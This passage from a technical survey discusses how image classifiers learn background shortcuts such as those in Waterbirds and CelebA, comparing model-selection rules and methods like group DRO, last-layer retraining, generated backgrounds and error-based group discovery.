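Suppose the validation accuracies matched these test accuracies. Choosing each method's setting by average accuracy would give a worst-group accuracy of 37.8% for standard training and 41.1% for group DRO, an apparent gain of three points. Choosing by worst-group accuracy would give 41.1% and 88.3%, a gain of 47 points from the same six networks.

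### The balanced validation set in Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues point out that their Waterbirds validation set is balanced although the training set is skewed, which a random split would not produce. They wanted to compare training methods using stable settings, and they warn that tuning by worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier on a skewed validation set.

The validation set has 266 waterbirds, 133 of them on land. With the training set's skew, only about 13 would be on land, and accuracy on them would be noisier to measure. For a model that classifies 85% of them correctly, the standard error would rise from √(0.85 × 0.15 / 133) = 3.1 points to √(0.85 × 0.15 / 13) = 9.9 points, and one bird would change the measured accuracy by almost eight points.

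This is enough to spoil many choices. If two checkpoints have true accuracies of 85% and 75% on waterbirds on land, and their mistakes are independent, a developer who compares them on 133 such birds would pick the worse one about 2% of the time. With 13 birds, and a coin toss to settle ties, that rises to about 26%. Trying more candidates doesn't help much either. If 20 networks all had a true accuracy of 85%, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them got all 13 birds right by luck.

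On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy, against 88.0% for a simpler method that shows the network every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues had tuned both methods on the balanced validation set. A skewed validation set would be too noisy to reveal differences of that size between settings.

The balanced validation set also helps developers who never look at the group labels. Half of its images show the unusual background, so those images get half the weight in a plain average, which would favour B by 20 points in the example above. But balancing a validation set requires knowing the groups, so a method tuned on Waterbirds by average accuracy benefits from group labels indirectly, even if its code never reads them.

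### Three rules for choosing a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, examined the same problem for test images from new sources. They call each source a domain, which might be one camera location or one style of drawing. They distinguish three rules that researchers had often used without saying which:

- **Training-domain validation.** The developer sets aside part of every training domain, pools these parts and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test images resemble the training images.
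- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.** For each combination of settings, the developer trains one model per training domain, leaving that domain out and then measuring accuracy on it. The settings with the best average win, and the developer retrains with them on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains are like random draws from one population of domains.
- **Test-domain validation.** The developer keeps the model with the highest accuracy on images from the test domain. This assumes access to data that are supposed to be unseen.

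Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider validating on data from the test domain a valid benchmarking method. They report it as an "oracle" result and allow only 20 evaluations on the test domain, one for each combination of settings, with no choice of when to stop training. The standard way of tuning on Waterbirds is closest to this method, since its validation and test sets have the same mix of groups, but it usually lacks these restrictions.

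The rule can change the ranking of methods. These are average accuracies for standard training and invariant risk minimisation on coloured digits, where the link between colour and label differs between domains, and on the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita:

| Selection rule | Digits, standard | Digits, invariant | Camera traps, standard | Camera traps, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 52.0% | 51.8% | 47.2% | 47.9% |
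| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 46.2% | 44.0% |
| Test-domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 52.7% | 50.9% |

On the digits, invariant risk minimisation beats standard training by 12 points if the researcher may look at the test domain during validation, and is no better otherwise. On the camera traps, looking at the test domain slightly favours standard training. Leave-one-domain-out validation does especially badly on the digits. One likely reason is that there are only three domains, so with one reserved for testing and another left out, each trial model trains on a single domain and invariant risk minimisation has no second domain to compare it with.

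Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that the people who propose the method should supply that rule.

The validation set can also be a compromise between the training domains and the test domain. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths in intensive care from patients' records rather than images. They added an artificial yes-or-no feature that agreed with the outcome for 80% to 100% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in a validation region and 10% in the test region. This made the training set skewed, the validation set balanced and the test set inverted. They tried ten random combinations of settings per method and repeated the search five times.

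When models were chosen using held-out patients from the training regions, standard training had an AUC of 30.5% in the test region, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Choosing them using the validation region instead raised the AUC to 67.8%, a gain of 37.3 points. The best of the seven alternative training methods gained only 9.5 points over standard training when models were chosen using the held-out patients, so changing the validation data helped about four times as much as changing the training method.

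This benefit depended on a strong correlation between the feature and the outcome. When they agreed for 70% of training patients on average, standard training scored almost the same under both selection rules (69.4% and 69.7%). On unmodified chest X-rays from four sources, standard training was no better at detecting pneumonia when the model was chosen on a separate source (69.7%) than when it was chosen on the training sources (71.8%). A separate validation domain is evidently useful when the spurious correlation is weaker there than in training, but a developer may have no way of knowing whether it is.

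### How much test-domain validation leaks

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured the leakage from test-domain validation. They trained on three domains of a dataset and tested on three others. They compared the highest test accuracy across all settings with the test accuracy of the model that did best on held-out training data. The difference was 0.49 and 1.26 points for the two splits of NICO++, and 0.07 and 0.82 points for those of DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, drawings and paintings.

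The leakage shrank when one choice of settings had to work for several test domains, falling to between 0.04 and 0.72 points with all three. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each trained model on more than one domain. They also note that leakage can remain even under a strict rule, because researchers may have already used test results to narrow the range of settings.

The gain is only about one point because these test domains differ from the training domains mainly in context or style. A model that does well on one therefore tends to do well on the other, so validating on the test domain helps little. In the results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, switching from training-domain to test-domain validation raised accuracy by 5.5 points for standard training on the camera traps, and by 18.4 points for invariant risk minimisation on the coloured digits. Inverted test sets resemble the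 digits more than they resemble DomainNet, so the smaller estimates probably understate the problem for background bias.

### Is it fair to assume group labels for validation?

Many debiasing methods train without group labels but use them to choose settings. Defenders of this practice argue that developers need some group information, because average accuracy on skewed data can lead them to keep the wrong model. The two checkpoints and the CelebA results support this claim, although the claim leaves open whether the information has to come from human labels.

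Labelling a validation set is also claimed to take little work, but a balanced one takes more than its size suggests. Waterbirds has four training images for every validation image, so labelling only the validation images appears to save most of the work. But to find 133 waterbirds on land in data as skewed as the training set, someone would have to check the backgrounds of about 2,600 waterbirds, more than twice as many as the training set contains.

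The developer must also know which attribute to label. This is the weakest premise, since a labelled validation set can only reveal a bias that somebody has already thought of. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, built a dataset to test the effect of a second bias. Each image has a photograph at the top, which determines the label, and a coloured digit or item of clothing at the bottom. Both the colour and the type of the lower picture correlate with the label in training, but the researchers treated only the type as known.

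They then used one training method and chose its settings in two ways, with group labels for the known attribute and with no group labels. Choosing with the labels gave lower worst-group accuracy over the groups formed by both attributes, so incomplete labels can be worse than none. This didn't happen on UrbanCars, which also has two spurious attributes. Choosing with labels gave 83.5% there and choosing without them gave 82.1%, a difference within the variation between runs.

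Anyone who has the labels could also train on them, for instance by refitting the network's last layer. This weakens the last claim, that the comparison is fair because every method gets the same labels. In Ghaznavi and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds and CelebA, training on the labels beat every method that used them only to choose settings. Anyone who uses the labels only to choose settings therefore needs a reason for not training on them too.

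Some papers also use validation labels indirectly, by taking settings from earlier work. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (Roburin, Corbière and colleagues, 2022) points out that two methods for finding groups automatically used settings from the original work on group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues had found those settings with true group labels. Yu and colleagues argue that using labelled groups to choose a model should count as oracle selection, at least for methods presented as needing no group information.

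Validation data with group labels are a reasonable basis for comparing methods of training against a known bias, provided that each method may use the labels in any way. They can't support a claim that a method works without group labels.

### CelebA without validation groups

Results on CelebA show most clearly how much such claims depend on the labels. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects worst-group accuracies for methods that don't use group labels in training. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure give extra weight to images that a first network finds hard. MaskTune hides the parts of the image that a first network relied on most. CoBalT, which the paper introduces, balances visual concepts that it finds in the images.

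| Method | Chosen with validation groups | Chosen without them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | not reported | 47.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.5% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| MaskTune | not reported | 78.0% |
| CoBalT, by average accuracy | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| CoBalT, by inferred groups | 88.0% | 89.2% |

Without group labels in the validation set, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure did worse than standard training, which they were supposed to improve on. Both methods have settings that control how strongly they favour the hard images, and a developer who tunes these settings by average accuracy on a skewed validation set has little reason to favour those images enough.

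Arefin and colleagues took the table's figures for the other methods from several earlier papers, so the table is not one controlled experiment. Choosing models by average accuracy should raise average accuracy, but Just Train Twice averaged 88.1% with validation groups and 88.0% without, and Learning from Failure averaged 85.1% both times. Some of these figures may be matched to the wrong models. The size of the drops is therefore uncertain, though their direction agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' results for group DRO.

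When the researchers chose CoBalT's stopping point by average accuracy, its score fell seven points on CelebA but stayed at 90.6% on Waterbirds. This is probably because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced, so birds on unusual backgrounds already count for half of the average.

### Substitutes for group labels

The simplest substitute is worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one class, which needs only the ordinary class labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues found it surprisingly effective for choosing models across a range of datasets.

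Worst-class accuracy would not help with the cows and camels, because each checkpoint is equally accurate on both animals. It should work better when the minority group belongs to a small class, as in CelebA. A network that uses gender to predict hair colour makes many of its mistakes on blond men, and these mistakes lower the accuracy on blond people much more than they lower the overall average. Even then, worst-class accuracy changes little if the group is a small part of its class. If 5% of waterbirds are on land, raising the accuracy on them from 65% to 95% raises the accuracy on all waterbirds by only 1.5 points.

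Other substitutes divide the validation images into likely groups automatically. Roburin and colleagues cluster the training images by texture and colour, assign the validation images to the same clusters, and treat each combination of cluster and class as a group. They then choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst group. Arefin and colleagues do the same with combinations of class and visual concept, and reach the 89.2% in the table. This is higher than the result with human labels, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

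Ghaznavi and colleagues use worst-environment accuracy:

worst-environment accuracy = min over inferred environments e of (images in e classified correctly) / (all images in e)

An environment here is a part of the validation set whose mix of groups differs from the mix elsewhere. The procedure uses the predictions of a network trained in the standard way to divide the validation images into two parts. It then divides each part by label, which gives four environments for a task with two classes.

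The environments don't have to match the true groups. Suppose 2% of the images in one environment have unusual backgrounds and 30% in another. Checkpoint A would score 97.8% in the first and 81.3% in the second, while B would score 94.8% and 92.0%. Comparing each checkpoint's lower score leads to the right choice, B. This works as long as one environment has clearly more than 8% unusual images, the share at which the two checkpoints tie.

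In the datasets with spurious correlations that Ghaznavi and colleagues studied, the minority group's share differed between a class's two environments by 28.7 percentage points on average. They compared choosing by these environments with choosing by true groups, using the same training method. These are the worst-group accuracies on the test images, with standard deviations over three runs:

| Dataset | Chosen by true groups | Chosen by inferred environments |
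|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.4 ± 0.3% | 88.4 ± 3.1% |
| CelebA | 84.6 ± 1.6% | 85.3 ± 0.4% |
| UrbanCars | 83.5 ± 1.7% | 82.1 ± 0.9% |

The averages are close, but on Waterbirds the results varied much more from run to run, and three runs are too few to tell whether small differences are real. The method also depends on the first network having learned the bias in a way that affects its predictions. On two text datasets whose problem was mainly rare attributes or classes, the environments differed by no more than two points in the classes that the researchers report were poorly separated. They therefore limit the method to spurious correlations, and warn that it may work poorly on small datasets.

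Researchers have not settled on one rule for using the validation set to select models. Among the 2026 studies, Müller and Berens selected models by validation loss, while Luo and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues used validation sets that resembled their test sets. The worst-group accuracies in these studies can therefore reflect very different amounts of advance information about the test set.

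## Training with group labels and held-out data

Developers can use group labels to train a network as well as to choose between trained versions. They can weight minority groups more heavily in the loss, refit part of the network on held-out images, or give the training images new backgrounds.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues write the objective as

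θ̂ = arg min over θ of max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ over images i in g of ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where n_g is the number of training images in group g. The method uses the ordinary training split and needs a group label for every image in it. Developers usually also use group labels in the validation set to choose the settings. The network never receives the group label as an input, so test images don't need one.

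Computing the loss over whole groups at every step would be slow, so the algorithm keeps a running weight for each group:

1. Start with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Draw a small batch of training images and compute each group's loss.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network, counting each group's loss in proportion to its weight.

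Suppose η is 0.01 and the loss is 2 units higher for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land. The weight of the waterbirds relative to the landbirds then grows by about 2% per step, and by a factor of seven over 100 steps if the difference persists. Training takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

The objective alone is not enough. A large network can classify every training image correctly, and its loss is then close to zero in every group. The average and the maximum are both near their minimum, so the two objectives no longer favour different networks. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used stronger regularisation, meaning restrictions that keep a network from fitting its training data exactly. These are the worst-group accuracies on the Waterbirds test set:

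| Setting | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty on large weights | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Penalty 10,000 times stronger | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Usual penalty, training stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The strong penalty prevented both networks from fitting all the training images, which hurt standard training but helped group DRO. Standard training lost accuracy on the minority images, which count for little in the average. Its worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training set, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

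Sagawa and colleagues found that, under the usual regularisation penalty, group DRO scored 17 points higher than standard training on Waterbirds, but both methods scored 41.1% on CelebA. Their conclusion that group DRO does no better without strong regularisation therefore holds for CelebA but not for Waterbirds. Both Waterbirds networks had fitted every training image, so the difference must come from how training reached that fit.

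The gap between training and test loss is larger in small groups, so the researchers also added an estimate of this gap, C / √n_g, to each group's loss before taking the maximum. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Subsampling and reweighting

A simpler use of the same labels is to balance the groups before training. Subsampling keeps every image in the smallest group and draws the same number at random from each of the others. Reweighting keeps every image but draws from each group equally often. The last column below shows how many times each image appears, on average, in 4,795 draws, the size of the Waterbirds training set.

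| Group | Training images | Kept by subsampling | Appearances per image with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 56 (1.6%) | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 56 (30%) | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 (100%) | 21.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 56 (5.3%) | 1.1 |

Subsampling leaves 224 images and discards the other 4,571. The scene then says nothing about the bird, and the class imbalance is gone too.

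Idrissi and colleagues found in 2022 that subsampling is a strong baseline, despite the loss of 95% of the data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list its worst-group accuracy as 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA. Pretraining probably helps, since the network already has useful features and needs the 224 remaining images only to adapt them.

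Reweighting has the same weakness as group DRO. If the network has memorised the 56 waterbirds on land, their loss is near zero, so showing them 21 times as often changes little. With regularisation, reweighting came within about three points of group DRO on Waterbirds in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

Reweighting also fixes each group's weight in advance, although some groups are harder to fit than others of the same size. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group. Better weights might not have solved the problem. Sagawa and colleagues give a toy example with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. This can't happen when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural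 network's loss is not convex.

### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues leave most of the network as standard training made it. The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the earlier layers extract from the image. Their method, deep feature reweighting, changes only these weights:

1. Train the network in the standard way on the skewed training set, without group labels.
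2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Take a group-balanced subset of the validation set. In Waterbirds this is 133 images per group, or 532 in all.
4. Fit a new last layer to these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random subsets and average the weights.

The developer chooses the strength of the penalty by fitting on one half of the validation set and testing on the other. The method needs group labels only for the validation set. It raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA.

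A new last layer can only recombine existing features, so the standard network must have learned to recognise the birds. Suppose the bird's shape contributes one point to the score and the scenery two. A waterbird on land then gets 1 − 2 = −1 points for "waterbird", and the network calls it a landbird. In balanced images the scenery doesn't predict the label, so refitting the last layer on them shrinks the scenery's weight, and the bird's shape then determines the prediction.

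Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing networks on birds against plain grey. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Training images | Birds on land and water | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation strength 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Correlation strength 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Correlation strength 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without minority images recognised birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the one trained on balanced data. It had learned good features for birds, but the scenery had more influence on its predictions. The network in the last row was trained on cut-outs, so it could not learn a link between scenery and label, yet real scenery still lowered its accuracy by 20 points.

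These features may have come from ImageNet, since all four networks were pretrained on it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a harder picture below, which defined the label. When the top digit also predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Refitting the last layer still let the networks classify the lower picture well if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or a truck. So a network can fail to learn the object when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly and the object is much harder to learn.

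This method also needs minority images for the refit, even when the features are good. When Roder and Schweighofer removed those images from Waterbirds, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.7% to 15.1%, below the 33.4% of standard training.

The method also works on less artificial data. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and refitted its last layer for the nine classes of ImageNet-9, using both original photographs and images of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Accuracy rose substantially on random backgrounds and dropped only slightly on the originals.

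### Balancing classes instead of groups

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked whether the refit needs group labels. They drew images from each class equally often, regardless of background. In one experiment, the images came from half of the validation set. In another, they trained the network on 95% of the training set and refitted the last layer on the held-out 5%. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

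| Images for the refit | What they balanced | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the validation set | Groups | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| Half of the validation set | Classes | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| Half of the validation set | Nothing | 88.0% | 41.9% |
| 5% of the training set | Classes | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| No refit | Classes, throughout training | 72.6% | 66.3% |

On Waterbirds, balancing the classes of validation images works as well as balancing the groups, but only because each class in that validation set is already half on land and half on water. CelebA's validation set has roughly the same skew as its training set. Only 182 of its 3,056 blond people are men, so blond men make up 3% of the images drawn when the classes are balanced and 25% when the groups are balanced.

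The version that splits the training set is a better test of whether the method works without group labels, because it uses no validation images and the researchers tuned nothing. It gained about eight points on CelebA and nothing on Waterbirds, where 5% of the training set contains about three waterbirds on land. LaBonte and colleagues also report 77.4% on Waterbirds for the best of four ways of splitting the data, but a developer without group labels would have trouble knowing which split was best.

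Surprisingly, this works even though the held-out part has the same bias as the rest. Refitting on images that the network had already trained on brought almost no gain on CelebA (66.9%), probably because the network already classifies those images correctly, including the blond men, so they can't be used to detect that it relies too much on gender. LaBonte and colleagues leave the explanation open.

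Even a few dozen labelled minority images are worth having for the refit. The researchers varied the number of blond men in a refit set of 368 CelebA images while keeping the two classes equal in size. Worst-group accuracy was 61.1% with about two blond men, 78.2% with 23 and 88.7% with 92. Standard training without class balancing reached 44.1%.

### Giving the training images new backgrounds

When the training set has no minority images, a developer can try to make some. Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, recombines the birds and scenes of the training set:

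1. Divide 287 training images into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and label each patch as bird or background.
2. Train a second network on these labels and use it to find the bird in every training image.
3. Cut out the birds and fill the holes with a generative model.
4. Paste each bird, slightly resized, moved and rotated, onto a random background.
5. Train a classifier on the results in the standard way.

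The method chooses a background by picking one of the two classes at random, then picking a scene from that class's images. In Waterbirds, this gives every bird an equal chance of a land or water background without requiring scene labels. The method uses average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training.

AutoBackSwap reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% without minority images in the training set. Adding them raised it only slightly, to 93.8% in a version that used the type of each scene and 93.1% in one that drew from all scenes alike. The second version put about three quarters of the birds on land, but the share was the same for both kinds of bird, which removes the correlation between bird type and background.

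The quality of the cut-outs matters more than the quality of the backgrounds. Filling the holes with the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points. Masks that included some background around the bird did little harm, but masks that cut off parts of the bird lowered accuracy sharply, probably because the missing parts stayed in the background.

The gains also vary between datasets. On the dataset of four vehicle types, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. On the easy one-to-one version of Spawrious, it scored 88.9%, no better than standard training, and on the hard many-to-many version it reached only 64.3%.

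Luo and colleagues generate whole new images instead of swapping backgrounds. Their method, SAGE, uses no group labels and does not touch the validation set:

1. Group the training images of each class into clusters by their CLIP features.
2. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, so that it learns a new "word" for each cluster.
3. Generate as many new images as the training set has, favouring small clusters, and train a classifier on old and new images together.
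4. Generate a second set with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters, and refit the last layer on it.

SAGE reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. Most of the gain comes from the final refit. Without it, the extra training images raised accuracy on Waterbirds only from 73.2% to 77.5%. Training on the original images and refitting on generated ones gave up to 88.6%, close to the 89.7% from refitting on real balanced images. That was the best result from three sizes for the generated set, and the other two gave 84.1% and 85.9%. Without group labels, it is hard to tell in advance which size to use.

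Yadav and colleagues generate new backgrounds around the original object. Their method, generative randomisation, needs group labels in both the training and validation sets. One pretrained model finds the object from its class name, another outlines it, and a third generates four new backgrounds from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". The classifier first learns to give similar features to the same object on different backgrounds. It then trains for two passes through the data with the groups weighted equally, and for four more with group DRO.

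This method scored 92.5 ± 0.3% on Waterbirds, against 92.3 ± 0.4% for last-layer retraining in the same comparison, so it has no clear lead there despite being much more elaborate. It leads on MetaShift, with 81.7% against 72.8%. Skipping the stage that compares an object's different backgrounds lowered its Waterbirds score to 89.6%, so adding varied images to the training set accounts for only part of the result.

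### Removing the background from a vision-language model

CLIP and similar vision-language models turn images and texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that can be compared with each other. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) found that the embedding of a scene is close to the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. On a scale where 1 means that the two point in the same direction, CLIP scored 0.82, the newer SigLIP 2 scored 0.91, and a similar network trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.72.

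If embeddings add up in this way, averaging can cancel the background. The researchers paste one cut-out object onto K random backgrounds and average the embeddings:

anchor ≈ object + (1/K) · Σ over k of background k

As K grows, the second term approaches the average background, which is the same for every object and so can't help distinguish classes. The researchers then train the model to place each object, when shown on new backgrounds, as close as possible to its anchor. Finally, they freeze the model and fit a linear classifier to its embeddings by standard training. The method needs outlines of some objects (about 50 are enough for near-best results) but no group labels.

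Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was above 90% even at a correlation strength of 100%. Unmodified CLIP, without any training on the task, scored 51.3%.

The 100% figure applies only to the images for the final classifier. Before that, the model trains on birds from CUB pasted onto scenes from Places, the same two collections that Waterbirds uses. It has therefore already seen many birds on unusual backgrounds, pasted in much the same way. Zaazou and Thomas trained a control model on the same composites with ordinary class labels, and it did worse, so the composites alone don't explain the result. They also tested the method on real photographs from CounterAnimal and NICO++ to check that it had not simply adapted to pasted images.

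### Counting the held-out images

These methods all report a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but they fit their parameters to different images and use different labels.

| Method | Images it trains on | Labels besides the class | Waterbirds | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training set | Groups, training and validation | 91.4% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Subsampling | 224 training images | Groups, training and validation | 89.1% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
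| Last-layer retraining | Training and validation sets | Groups, validation | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| AutoBackSwap | Recombined training images | Bird patches in 287 images | 92.2%, no minority images | Roder and Schweighofer |
| SAGE | Training set and generated images | None | 89.5% | Luo and colleagues |
| Generative randomisation | Training images with new backgrounds | Groups, training and validation | 92.5% | Yadav and colleagues |
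| Background-invariant embeddings | Composites, then training set | Object outlines | Over 90%, no minority images | Zaazou and Thomas |

Last-layer retraining appears to beat group DRO by 1.5 points with far fewer group labels, but it also trains on validation images that group DRO uses only to choose settings. In Waterbirds, the validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

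LaBonte and colleagues report figures that separate the effect of extra images from that of balancing groups. When they added half of the validation set to the training set and trained with balanced classes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 81.9%. Refitting the last layer on balanced groups from the same half gave 92.4%. Almost half of the 20-point gain therefore requires only the extra images, not a debiasing method. On CelebA, where the validation images are as skewed as the training images, adding them raised accuracy by less than one point, so nearly all of the gain comes from balancing the groups.

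Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training on any available group-labelled validation images. This is good advice for developers, but the table is still not a fair test of training methods, because group DRO might also improve if it trained on the same images.

Spread Spurious Attribute is a fairer comparison for last-layer retraining because it has the same data and labels. It uses the labelled validation images to guess the groups of the training images, then trains with group DRO. Kirichenko and colleagues list it at 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, against 92.9% and 88.3% for last-layer retraining, their own method. The 1.5-point difference on CelebA is about the size of the variation between runs.

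The generative methods also bring in outside information, since their image generators were trained on huge image collections that must include many birds on unusual backgrounds. This extra information doesn't automatically help. When Luo and colleagues added ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures of the two classes to the Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.5%.

Scores for the same method vary more between laboratories than most of the scores in the table differ from each other. For standard training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% in one experiment, Yadav and colleagues report 70.8%, and Roder and Schweighofer report 74.9%. For Group DRO, Yadav and colleagues report 91.6%, while Roder and Schweighofer, who chose stopping points without group labels, report 82.2%. A lead of one or two points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one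 method is better. A fair comparison would give every method the same training images, validation images and labels, allow each method to train on any of them, and include standard training on all the images as a baseline.

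## Finding the groups when backgrounds are not labelled

Group DRO, subsampling and last-layer retraining on balanced groups all need group labels. Several other methods try to infer the groups from a biased classifier's mistakes. Predicting the class from the background fails only on the minority images, so a biased network's errors roughly identify them. A developer can then split each class by whether the network's predictions were right or wrong, and use that split in place of the missing group labels.

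### Collecting a first network's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this idea into a short procedure:

1. Train a network in the standard way for T passes through the training set.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which every image from the error set appears λ times and every other image appears once.
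4. Train a second network on this set in the standard way.

The table shows how the length of the first stage affects the result for the 600 training photographs of cows and camels, with about 570 on the usual background and 30 on the unusual one. It uses λ = 19 and invented error counts.

| First network | Errors on 30 unusual images | Errors on 570 usual images | Unusual share in second stage |
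|---|---|---|---|
| Barely trained, still guessing | 15 | 285 | 5% |
| Follows the background rule exactly | 30 | 0 | 50% |
| Mostly follows the background rule | 24 | 12 | 37% |
| Has memorised most exceptions | 3 | 0 | 13% |
| Has memorised all exceptions | 0 | 0 | 5% |

In the second row, the 30 unusual images appear 19 times each, for a total of 570, and the ground no longer predicts the animal. The last row has no images to repeat, so the second stage is standard training again. Large networks do reach this point, as those of Sagawa and colleagues did. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied T from 20 to 100 passes. The second network's worst-group accuracy was high for T between 40 and 60 and fell on either side.

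The method therefore depends on choosing T and λ well. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for standard training. Choosing by average accuracy gave 62.5%, even though the Waterbirds validation set is balanced. Their averages appear to weight each group by its share of the training set, which would cancel the benefit of balancing.

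A small number of validation labels may be enough. The result was 84.0% with a fifth of the Waterbirds validation set, 86.9% with a tenth, and 76.0% with a twentieth. A tenth contains only about 13 waterbirds on land, so the 86.9% is probably partly due to luck.

### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues had group labels for the training images too, and used them afterwards to examine the error set. Their figures imply that it held roughly 260 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images:

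| Group | Training images | In the error set (approximate) | Share of the group caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70 | 38% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 138 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% |

The error set includes most of the smallest group, but more than half of its images show birds on their usual background. Nearly all of these are waterbirds on water, which a classifier that used only the background would get right. Liu and colleagues suggest that the class imbalance in Waterbirds explains these errors, because it makes the network more likely to predict "landbird".

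A formula in Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, predicts a purer error set. Let ρ be the correlation strength and ε the probability that the network's answer departs from the background rule. Then

minority share of the errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 0.049 / 0.068 = 72%. It falls to 50% at ε = 0.05, because even a small error rate on a large majority produces many errors. The error set above has a minority share of about 46%. No single value of ε describes it, since the network misclassified about 3% of the images on usual backgrounds but only half of those on unusual ones. The network was already using the birds to some extent, which the formula does not account for.

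### Searching for a split that fails

Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, look for the groups by reversing the usual purpose of a split. Their algorithm searches for a division of the data on which a classifier trained on one part fails on the other. It uses two networks. The Predictor classifies images, and the Splitter takes an image with its label and gives the probability that it belongs in the training part. The loop runs as follows:

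1. Divide the data at random.
2. Train a new Predictor on the training part, holding out a third of that part to decide when to stop.
3. Test the Predictor on the test part and compare its accuracy on the two parts.
4. Adjust the Splitter so that it moves test images the Predictor got right to the training part and keeps those it got wrong in the test part.
5. Divide the data again with the adjusted Splitter and return to step 2, until the gap in accuracy stops growing. This usually takes no more than 50 rounds.

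Starting with a new Predictor each time matters, because an old one would remember images from earlier training parts.

Left to itself, the Splitter could succeed in uninteresting ways. It could put five of the 1,000 cow and camel photographs in the training part, too few to learn from. It could also put every cow in the training part and every camel in the test part, so that the Predictor always answers "cow" and scores zero. Bao and Barzilay exclude such splits with two penalties:

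size penalty = KL(actual shares of the two parts ‖ 75% training, 25% test)

label penalty = KL(labels in the training part ‖ labels overall) + KL(labels in the test part ‖ labels overall)

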